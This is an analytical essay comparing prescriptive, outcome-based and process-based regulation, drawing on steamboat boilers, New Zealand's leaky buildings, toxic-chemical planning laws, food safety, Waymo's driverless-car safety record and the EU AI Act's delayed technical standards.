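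Deaths on the western rivers fell sharply, from an average of 0.096 per million person-miles in the eight years up to 1852 to 0.028 in the eight years after, based on yearly figures compiled by Langlois and colleagues. But travel had been getting safer for decades as builders improved boilers and fitted pumps that kept working while the boat was stopped. Langlois and colleagues therefore projected the earlier trend forward to estimate the explosion rate without the law. For 1853 they projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, while the actual rate was 0.0022. By 1860 the gap had narrowed, with a projected rate of 0.0037 and an actual rate of 0.0022. They detected no effect from the law of 1838.

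Their evidence for the 1852 law is fairly good for a historical case, but it covers only eight years, and the law changed so many things at once that nobody can isolate the effect of the pressure test. Boats without passengers stayed under the old inspection system, but they do not compare those boats with passenger boats. They also suggest that federally funded research may have improved safety more than regulation did, but this is conjecture because their statistical model includes no measure of the research.

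The American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued its first boiler code, with detailed rules for design and construction, in 1914–15. Congress had imposed a binding test about sixty years before the profession had this common design code.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

By contrast, New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the Building Act of 1991 introduced the code, which took effect on 1 January 1993, to encourage innovation and efficiency in construction.

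One requirement was to keep the rain out. In many houses built over the following decade, water got behind the outer cladding and rotted the timber frame, often for years before the owners noticed. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* puts the number of leaky and mouldy buildings at up to nearly 90,000. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate of NZ$11.3 billion in liabilities, roughly 6 per cent of the country's annual output. Higher estimates reached NZ$33 billion, assuming 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

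The law required houses to stay dry, but the official who approved a new house could not observe whether it would. That depended on how its sealants aged and how carefully somebody had fitted the joints around the windows, most of which the finished wall hid. A laboratory can spray water at a sample of cladding for an afternoon, but that is a poor substitute for ten winters on a real house. Officials therefore had to predict the result, and they had the least experience with the new materials and methods that the reform was meant to encourage. On the grid, by contrast, NERC can measure each area's frequency response after ordinary disturbances every year.

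*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* distinguishes the risk that people could have assessed in advance from uncertainty about how a performance-based regime would affect the industry. The government had no good process for handling that uncertainty. Local authorities ran the system separately, with too little feedback on how it was working. Insurance and lawsuits did not make up for these weaknesses, because insurers and courts were also poor at identifying and pricing the main causes of leaks.

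Earlier official reviews had blamed the performance-based law itself. The political scientist Peter May, who analysed the crisis in *Law & Policy* in 2003, put more of the blame on weak accountability. He argued that the regime had given builders flexibility without making anyone sufficiently answerable for the results. The government seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, it replaced the regime in 2004 with one that was more conservative but still performance-based.

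Rules about results can also fail where measurement is quick. American regulators set emissions limits for truck engines and checked them in a laboratory, averaging the results over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. According to The Regulatory Review, the engines passed, but on the road their onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix for responsiveness instead of low emissions, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars later did. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* identifies cost as another problem when a regulator would have to monitor hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes continuously. It also points out that a performance standard gives firms no more freedom than a prescriptive one if there is only one feasible way to comply. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) advises governments to look closely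 at enforcement and likely side effects before choosing a performance standard over the alternatives.

### Factories that had to write a plan

Massachusetts requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to trace how those chemicals move through the plant, look for ways to use less, and write a plan. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the firm need not carry it out, and the public cannot read it (Coglianese and Lazer, *Management-Based Regulation*, 2003). The state hoped that firms forced to look would find changes that saved them money. In one survey, about 80 per cent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified.

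The state credits the law with part of a 41 per cent fall in the use of toxic chemicals between 1990 and 1999, and an 87 per cent fall in emissions. But many other New England states without a comparable law also had better-than-average declines in emissions.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, made a stronger comparison. Fourteen states had passed planning laws of this kind, and she compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using data that tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. The plants that had to plan cut the total weight of toxic chemicals they released by more and were more likely to adopt measures that prevent pollution at its source.

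This is the best evidence in these cases that a process-based requirement can change a physical result, but it doesn't come from an experiment. States chose whether to pass a planning law, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected pollution. The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of releases reported by the plants themselves. Plants must report only if they use more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical, so a plant can drop out of the data while still releasing it. The figures also count a pound of a mild chemical the same as a pound of a dangerous one.

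Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, examined state pollution-prevention programmes at nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that they cut the average plant's yearly releases by 11 to 15 per cent. Most of these programmes offered advice, grants or awards, so the figure does not measure the effect of the planning laws Bennear studied. Bui and Kapon also found that filing fees and penalties for not reporting affected releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor.

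### Matching the rule to the problem

Coglianese and Lazer explain these differences by how hard it is for a government to get the information it needs. Prescribing equipment makes sense when firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, because the same equipment then suits nearly all of them. Requiring a result makes sense when the government can easily measure that result or something closely correlated with it. When firms vary a lot and results are hard to measure, the government knows too little for either approach. Firms know their own operations better, so the government may do best to require them to analyse their hazards and act on what they find.

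| Case | Could the government measure the result cheaply? | Were the regulated things alike? | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Not before an explosion, but a pressure test was a good proxy | Largely, since western boats shared one basic design | Mainly prescriptive |
| New Zealand houses | Not at approval | No, and methods were changing | Outcome-based |
| Factories using toxic chemicals | Partly, from the plants' own reports | No | Process-based |

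The cases fit the argument fairly well, though the factories fit less well than the others. Congress prescribed methods for boilers, a stable technology, while New Zealand required a result for houses that nobody could check in time. The factories were already reporting their releases in pounds, so a state could have tried to cap the releases directly, and Bennear could evaluate the planning laws only because those numbers existed. New Zealand's choice in 2004 also suggests that a government can sometimes repair a weak outcome-based regime without abandoning outcome-based rules. Three cases can illustrate the theory but are too few to confirm it.

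Coglianese and Lazer also work out when a duty to plan is enough. In their example, a firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a study of its plant will uncover a saving of $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will pay for one that costs less than that. But suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study will uncover a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, which exceeds the expected saving, so the firm is better off without the study. If the regulator requires one anyway, the firm has a reason to hide what it finds.

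A law like the one in Massachusetts can therefore require only planning if the plans mostly save firms money. Coglianese and Lazer think safety more often costs a firm more than the firm gains. In those cases, the regulator has to require firms to make a plan and carry it out, and needs enough expertise to judge both.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI systems have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to prescribe one design or list every harmful output. They would have developers document the purpose of a system, identify how it could fail, test it adversarially and keep monitoring it, perhaps with outside auditors. They would still allow specific rules for narrow problems. An AI-assisted brake could have to pass the same test as any other brake, and a regulator might require a chatbot to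 offer a crisis line to users who ask how to harm themselves.

They favor process-based rules for AI mainly because they think the alternatives fit worse. Their evidence that such rules reduce harm comes from regulation of toxic pollution and food safety, and they acknowledge that the rules never guarantee good results.

### When paperwork replaces safety

The main objection to process-based rules is that a firm can produce excellent documents and remain dangerous. Coglianese and Lazer take this objection seriously, and their best evidence comes from food safety rules. In the 1990s American regulators began to require meat, poultry and fish processors to identify each point in production where they could control a hazard, set a limit for that hazard, and keep records showing that they stayed within it. The regulators hoped to catch microbes, which inspectors could not detect by looking at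 and smelling carcasses.

The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year. In about half of the visits, the production line the agency had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector reviewed paperwork instead. Three years after the rule took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant all the time. They could check whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the training to judge whether the plan was good. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete.

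Yet the share of meat samples with Salmonella fell by about 10 to 60 per cent, depending on the product, and the combined incidence of seven bacterial infections that the government tracks fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other factors may have contributed. If the rule caused much of the improvement, firms can improve their practices even with defective plans. Either way, compliance with the paperwork was a poor measure of safety.

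Chemical plants are harder to judge because major accidents are rare and no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 40 per cent fall in the industry's damage claims between 1987 and 1997. The two federal planning rules date from 1992 and 1996, so neither could have affected claims in the early part of that period.

More inspectors would not entirely solve the problem. Governments use process-based rules because a firm understands its own hazards better than an outsider does, but the firm therefore also knows which hazards an inspector is unlikely to notice. It has little reason to write down the ones that would be expensive to fix. The regulator could set much more detailed requirements for the plan, but firms would then lose the flexibility that justified the approach. Coglianese and Lazer also concede that a government that knows too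 little to set technical limits may know too little to recognise good management. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, conclude that such strategies should be used more but are not reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection.

In addition to the plans, the Department of Agriculture set numerical limits for E. coli and Salmonella and tested samples itself. The limits could not have replaced the plans, because the samples were few and fresh meat sometimes has to leave the plant before laboratory results arrive. But they let the department check safety without depending on a company's own account. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's authority, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

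## Driverless cars, safety cases and crash rates

Regulators of driverless cars, like those of meat plants, can compare a company's paperwork with measured results. The company explains in writing why it believes its cars are safe, and crash reports from public roads later show how they perform. The driving software itself has no agreed official test. Engineers train much of it on examples instead of writing its rules, so an inspector cannot simply check it line by line against a specification.

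### What a company has to argue

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, the main claim might be that it can carry passengers around Phoenix without unreasonable risk. Engineers divide that into smaller claims, for instance that the car detects pedestrians at night and stops safely if a sensor fails. They support each one with evidence from simulations, test tracks and roads. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, says it judges each new software release against its own acceptance criteria and uses a safety case to justify that process.

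Two voluntary standards give engineers a common way to build the argument. One of them, UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a developer to write a safety case and have an independent assessor review it. It contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the case must either address or give a reason for leaving out. It also requires the developer to keep measuring after launch whether the case's assumptions hold. But it does not set a pass mark for driving or an acceptable level of risk.

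ISO 21448 covers cars that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software misreads its images. Under the standard, engineers look for conditions that trigger such mistakes, test the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must define "acceptable" and justify how much testing is enough. Both standards therefore describe how to argue for a threshold but let the developer choose it.

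### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two parallel texts on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. Under the first, Regulation 185, countries that have joined the relevant treaty would recognise each other's approvals. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, is a template for national law. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that a country can apply it through government approval or let manufacturers certify their own cars.

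Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) received the text for circulation on 28 July and gave countries six months from the date of its notice to object, so they can object until at least late January 2027. In the United States, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft template to inform the government's position and any later domestic rules.

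The central requirement is outcome-based. The car must be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. There is no agreed way to measure this, and *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the text does not prescribe a single performance metric.

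Most of the remaining requirements are process-based. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists a safety management system, a safety case, validation by simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after launch. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these measures than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Some requirements are prescriptive, such as the one for a device that records data around safety-related events.

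Basic definitions were still under discussion a month before adoption. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the matter to a later meeting. The drafting group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China has already based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions.

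### Counting crashes

Crashes are frequent enough to count and, unlike the leaks in New Zealand's houses, usually obvious at once. Regulators can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. The data for judging this outcome come from a process requirement, NHTSA's order that operators report crashes, including minor ones. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew a reduced version of that requirement for three years.

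Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The company calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate. Waymo's cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death by the same calculation, about 3 compared with an expected 58. Both comparisons include crashes that were another driver's fault.

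The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe.

Another adjustment raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to police. The true share may differ from city to city. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent lower. The comparison does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it leaves out freeways.

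Waymo did this analysis of its own product, which is a reason for caution, but it has published its method in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers first had to judge which reported crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in driverless operation.

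Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, although they did worse in Austin. Waymo's own figures now show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash. Together, these figures are strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do.

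### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much harder to judge. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile. The probability of seeing none is e^(−rn). To rule out a rate of r or higher with 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3.0 and n ≈ 3.0 / r

American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3.0 by that rate gives a required distance of about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. The same formula gives very different distances for other harms.

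| Event | Rate for human drivers | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million |
| A harm 100 times rarer than a road death | 1.09 per 10 billion miles | 27.5 billion |

The first two rates are for city streets where Waymo operates, and the third is a national average that includes freeways and country roads. Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the company says this is still too few for a statistically significant comparison of deaths in its cities, and it does not report deaths separately.

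The formula also shows that a short trial provides little evidence about a car's crash rate. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that the state's latest rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles. A car with the human injury-crash rate would have an 83 per cent chance of driving that far without an injury crash, and a car with five times that rate would still have a 39 per cent chance. The testing does give engineers a chance to find obvious faults.

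The formula also assumes that the driver stays the same, but software updates change it. Waymo pools miles from many software releases and says that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. Quartz (2026) reports a total of just over 220 million miles up to March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months. At that pace, a new version would need a few days to match the 0.8 million miles in the table, but well over a year to reach 275 million. Reaching the mileage for the rarest harm in the table would take about 140 years, and the company would have replaced the software many times by then.

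Past mileage is still informative if each version resembles the last. But somebody has to show that it does, and they can't do that with crash totals before release. Waymo therefore uses its safety framework, rather than its crash comparison, to decide before release whether a version is safe enough. It uses the crash data afterwards to check the framework.

### Closed lanes and a whole-fleet recall

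On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November.

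Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department acted because cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that safety problems had halted its California freeway rides for the second time that year.

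Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the company's entire fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. At the end of November, Waymo had no lasting repair for the closed-lane fault and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

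The other recall concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software to address that fault before it filed the recall.

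None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure. The comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not add to a count of injury crashes. California's regulator defined failure differently and counted driving into a work zone as a failure even if the workers get out of the way, whereas an injury count would have shown the problem only after a car hit somebody.

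The incidents also show how a good average can hide a fault shared by the whole fleet. If a Waymo misreads a row of cones, the next car with the same software may well do the same, as the three cars on Route 101 apparently did, whereas the human driver behind one who misread the cones would probably read them correctly. Because the software's errors are not independent, the usual statistics understate the uncertainty. Solar plants in California had the same weakness when their inverters shared a setting.

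Shared software does make repairs faster, and it lets Waymo take every car off the freeway at once. But updates do not always work. In November NHTSA began examining whether an earlier update had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed that update.

### How much confidence a safety case can give

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), two engineers who helped to introduce structured safety cases, doubt that current methods can justify much confidence in AI. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they draw on their experience with critical systems such as aircraft controls to argue that AI developers may address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to explain their claims to the public.

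Their main technical objection is that engineers don't understand in detail how a learned system works. Engineers therefore have to test it from the outside, with random inputs or deliberate attacks, which Bloomfield and Rushby say gives "very low confidence". Some critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this through operation alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 76 years for Waymo's whole fleet driving day and night.

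Aircraft engineers reach such rates because they understand how their software works and can show that it matches its specification. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from software failing to match its specification. The failures came from incomplete or mistaken safety requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. With learned software, engineers have trouble both getting the safety requirements right and showing that the software meets its specification.

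One proposed remedy is a guard, a simpler and well-understood component that monitors the learned one and intervenes when it leaves safe limits. This works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard can easily check a car's speed, but to check whether a lane is closed it would have to recognise the cones, which is probably much of the problem the learned component was meant to solve. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids that difficulty but means giving up freeway service.

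Bloomfield and Rushby still favour safety cases, because a good one shows the gaps in the evidence. They want engineers to attach doubts, which they call defeaters, to the claims in the argument. If a company claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, a defeater might be that a road crew could place the cones unusually far apart. The engineers must refute it with evidence or record it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe. An assessor can then see which doubts the company has answered, which a single test score would not show.

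This seems a fair reply to the charge that safety cases are empty paperwork, but only for doubts that somebody thinks of and writes down. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards. The company usually writes the case, so it has the incentive Coglianese and Lazer identified to leave out hazards that would be expensive to fix. Reports from the road can reveal some of what the case omits, provided regulators collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

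General-purpose AI models are a harder case, although their developers now write safety documents too. A robotaxi only drives, and its developer chooses the roads, but the developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know where customers will use it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building each application would have to do much of the hazard analysis. Regulators would also need a unit of use to replace the mile in failure rates, and a record of how often people fail at the same work.

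## The European Union's delayed AI standards

The European Union's AI Act covers systems that have no common unit of use comparable to the mile. Software that ranks job applicants and software that looks for tumours must meet the same broad duties. EU legislators adopted the Act in 2024 and left the technical detail to unfinished standards. By the autumn of 2026, only one of them had legal effect.

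### From a legal duty to a checkable requirement

Most of the Act's technical duties apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because their use is on a list in the Act, which includes education and law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU law, such as MRI scanners. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The system must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most providers may assess their own systems if they document the assessment thoroughly, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* National authorities check afterwards and can impose fines of up to €15 million.

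EU rules for machinery and lifts work the same way. Legislators state the result they want, and standards bodies work out how a company can show that it has achieved it. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that companies following the standard meet the legal duties it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, describe this as a shift in the burden of evidence, because a provider can point to a shared method that others have already examined instead of defending its own in detail. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company may also prove compliance in another way.

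The standards process for the AI Act began in May 2023, when the Commission sent formal request M/593 to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021. Its experts come from national delegations, and their drafts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the legal provisions they support, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the mapping. The draft then goes to a public enquiry and normally to a formal vote of the national standards bodies. If it passes, the Commission can cite it, although a successful vote, like a successful NERC ballot, doesn't prove that engineers agree.

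### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

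In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted a package of measures they called exceptional to get the standards out by the last quarter of 2026. They told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a draft if its public enquiry went well. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where members already found it hard to agree.

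CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. But if a draft skips the formal vote, the committee will not address enquiry comments until the next version. A standard could therefore take effect with faults that commenters had already pointed out. FERC accepted a similar risk in 2007 when it approved flawed grid standards, but it also ordered specific corrections.

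On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the law instead, in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Niestadt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the high-risk rules would have applied to listed uses six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and to regulated products after twelve months. Even if the tools never became available, the rules would have applied to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028. Telecoms companies wanted a year after the standards were in place, while the technology trade group CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates.

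Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the two backstops fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the remaining standards are ready. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026) reports that the legislators hoped fixed dates would make the law clearer and more predictable. Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have taken effect. The legislators named the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than they expected.

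### Which standards exist

The only harmonised standard is EN 18286, on quality management. In July 2026, JTC 21 had 35 documents under development, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, though only some of them support the Act. The catalogue of DIN, the German standards body, has more recent information on several drafts. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

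| Document | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft available, German edition of September 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft available since mid-2026 |
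| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft carries the date January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias, and quality of datasets | Under development |
| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy, and robustness | German projects began in August 2026, no draft listed |

At the start of 2026 the committee still planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the prEN 18229 series. It has since assigned Part 2 to transparency and moved accuracy and robustness into separate parts at the end of the series. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists Part 2 under its old title.

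EN 18286 suggests how long the remaining steps take. Its public enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* (2026), and the Commission cited it 349 days later. At the same pace, the accuracy standard would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027. Even then, companies would have no time to apply it before the first deadline. The two bodies cannot meet their target of late 2026 for accuracy and robustness.

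The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their developers to a code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Why one error rate cannot serve every use

Article 15 of the Act sets the requirements for accuracy and robustness. The Commission told the standards bodies to define accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than the statistical meaning, the share of answers that are correct. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use apps that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, to show why the statistical meaning is not enough. One such app had a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent.

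Suppose 100,000 people use an app and 200 of them have melanoma. A program that always answers "no melanoma" is right about the other 99,800, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent even though it misses every cancer. A second program finds 180 of the 200 cancers but raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy users, or 4,990 people, so its accuracy is about 95 per cent. A standard that required 99 per cent accuracy would therefore reject the program that finds most of the cancers and approve the one that finds none.

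Recall and precision describe the second program better. Its recall, the share of cancers it finds, is 90 per cent. Its precision, the share of flagged users who have cancer, is 180 out of 5,170, or about 3.5 per cent. If the developer makes the program more sensitive, recall rises but precision usually falls. Somebody has to decide how many needless appointments are acceptable for each cancer found.

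One way to express that decision is to count a missed cancer as U false alarms. The program that always says no then scores 200 × U penalty points, while the other scores 20 × U for the cancers it misses plus 4,990 for its false alarms. The second program is better when 180 × U exceeds 4,990, which means U is above about 28. Engineers can calculate this threshold, but they can't determine U by experiment. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people would object to weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service at all.

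The test data involve similar choices. Developers usually try to match the test set's mix of patients to the population that will use the product. With a limited number of photographs, they may get the right proportions of women and of black patients but still have very few black women, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well the app works for them. The acceptance threshold also depends on the app's role. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than the dermatologist, while one that only helps a family doctor decide whom to refer could be useful with a lower score.

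Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that uniform thresholds and prescribed metrics cannot work for Article 15. Their argument is convincing for a standard that covers every high-risk use at once, but weaker against a threshold for one use in one setting. NERC also had to judge which power losses were credible, and it then wrote the number into a binding standard. A health authority could do the same for melanoma apps in a particular role. So some of the questions that Article 15 leaves open look scientific but are decisions about values, which more research won't settle.

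### Robustness to what?

Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This is the part of the Act closest to grid reliability, but nobody has defined an AI equivalent of the grid's standard disturbances. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) start from the usual definition of a robust system as one that keeps performing well when its inputs change a little, then ask which aspect of performance must stay stable, and under which changes.

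Which performance measure a system must maintain depends on which errors matter. A filter that selects videos for children should keep its precision, because showing one harmful video is worse than hiding some harmless ones. A system that spots shoplifters may need to keep its recall if the shop can tolerate false alerts. The changes a system must withstand also depend on its use. A self-driving car has to withstand deliberate attempts to fool its cameras, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not face such attacks. Medical software may have to cope with a different scanner or a lower radiation dose. Testers can blur images or add noise to them, but for text they need typing errors and changes of wording.

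The type of model matters too. Tamponi and colleagues cite research in which batch normalisation, a common training technique, made models more accurate but left some of them more vulnerable to attack. A developer may therefore have to give up some accuracy to gain robustness. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both but does not specify how to balance them.

When one 2025 paper was written, the only robustness document the European bodies had adopted was a technical report on neural networks, which surveys assessment methods without setting limits. The paper recommends general standards for shared terms and principles, more detailed standards for each field, and a regularly updated collection of tests to keep guidance current between revisions.

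The current drafts are general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover how to choose, measure and validate metrics and what to document, but to leave the value judgements to providers. The Act already requires providers to list and justify their metrics and to report accuracy for the groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used. The risk-management draft similarly requires providers to set objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. ISO 21448, the driverless-car standard, also leaves the developer to define acceptable risk.

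### Standards for managing AI

A quality-management standard avoids most of these difficulties, because an auditor can check whether a company has a procedure without knowing the right error rate. EN 18286, which supports Article 17 of the Act, sets requirements for how a provider defines, runs and maintains its quality-management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with that article. The consumer group ANEC, which helped draft the standard, welcomed it in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) for turning legal requirements into processes that others can verify.

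ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, had already published a standard of the same type in 2023. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and a companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify such systems. A company can therefore hold a certificate for how it manages AI without any harmonised limit on how often its AI fails. The certificate gives no presumption of conformity under the Act, because the Commission has cited only EN 18286. JTC 21 could have relied more on international work, but ETUC (2024), the European trade union confederation, reported in September 2024 that the committee had declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

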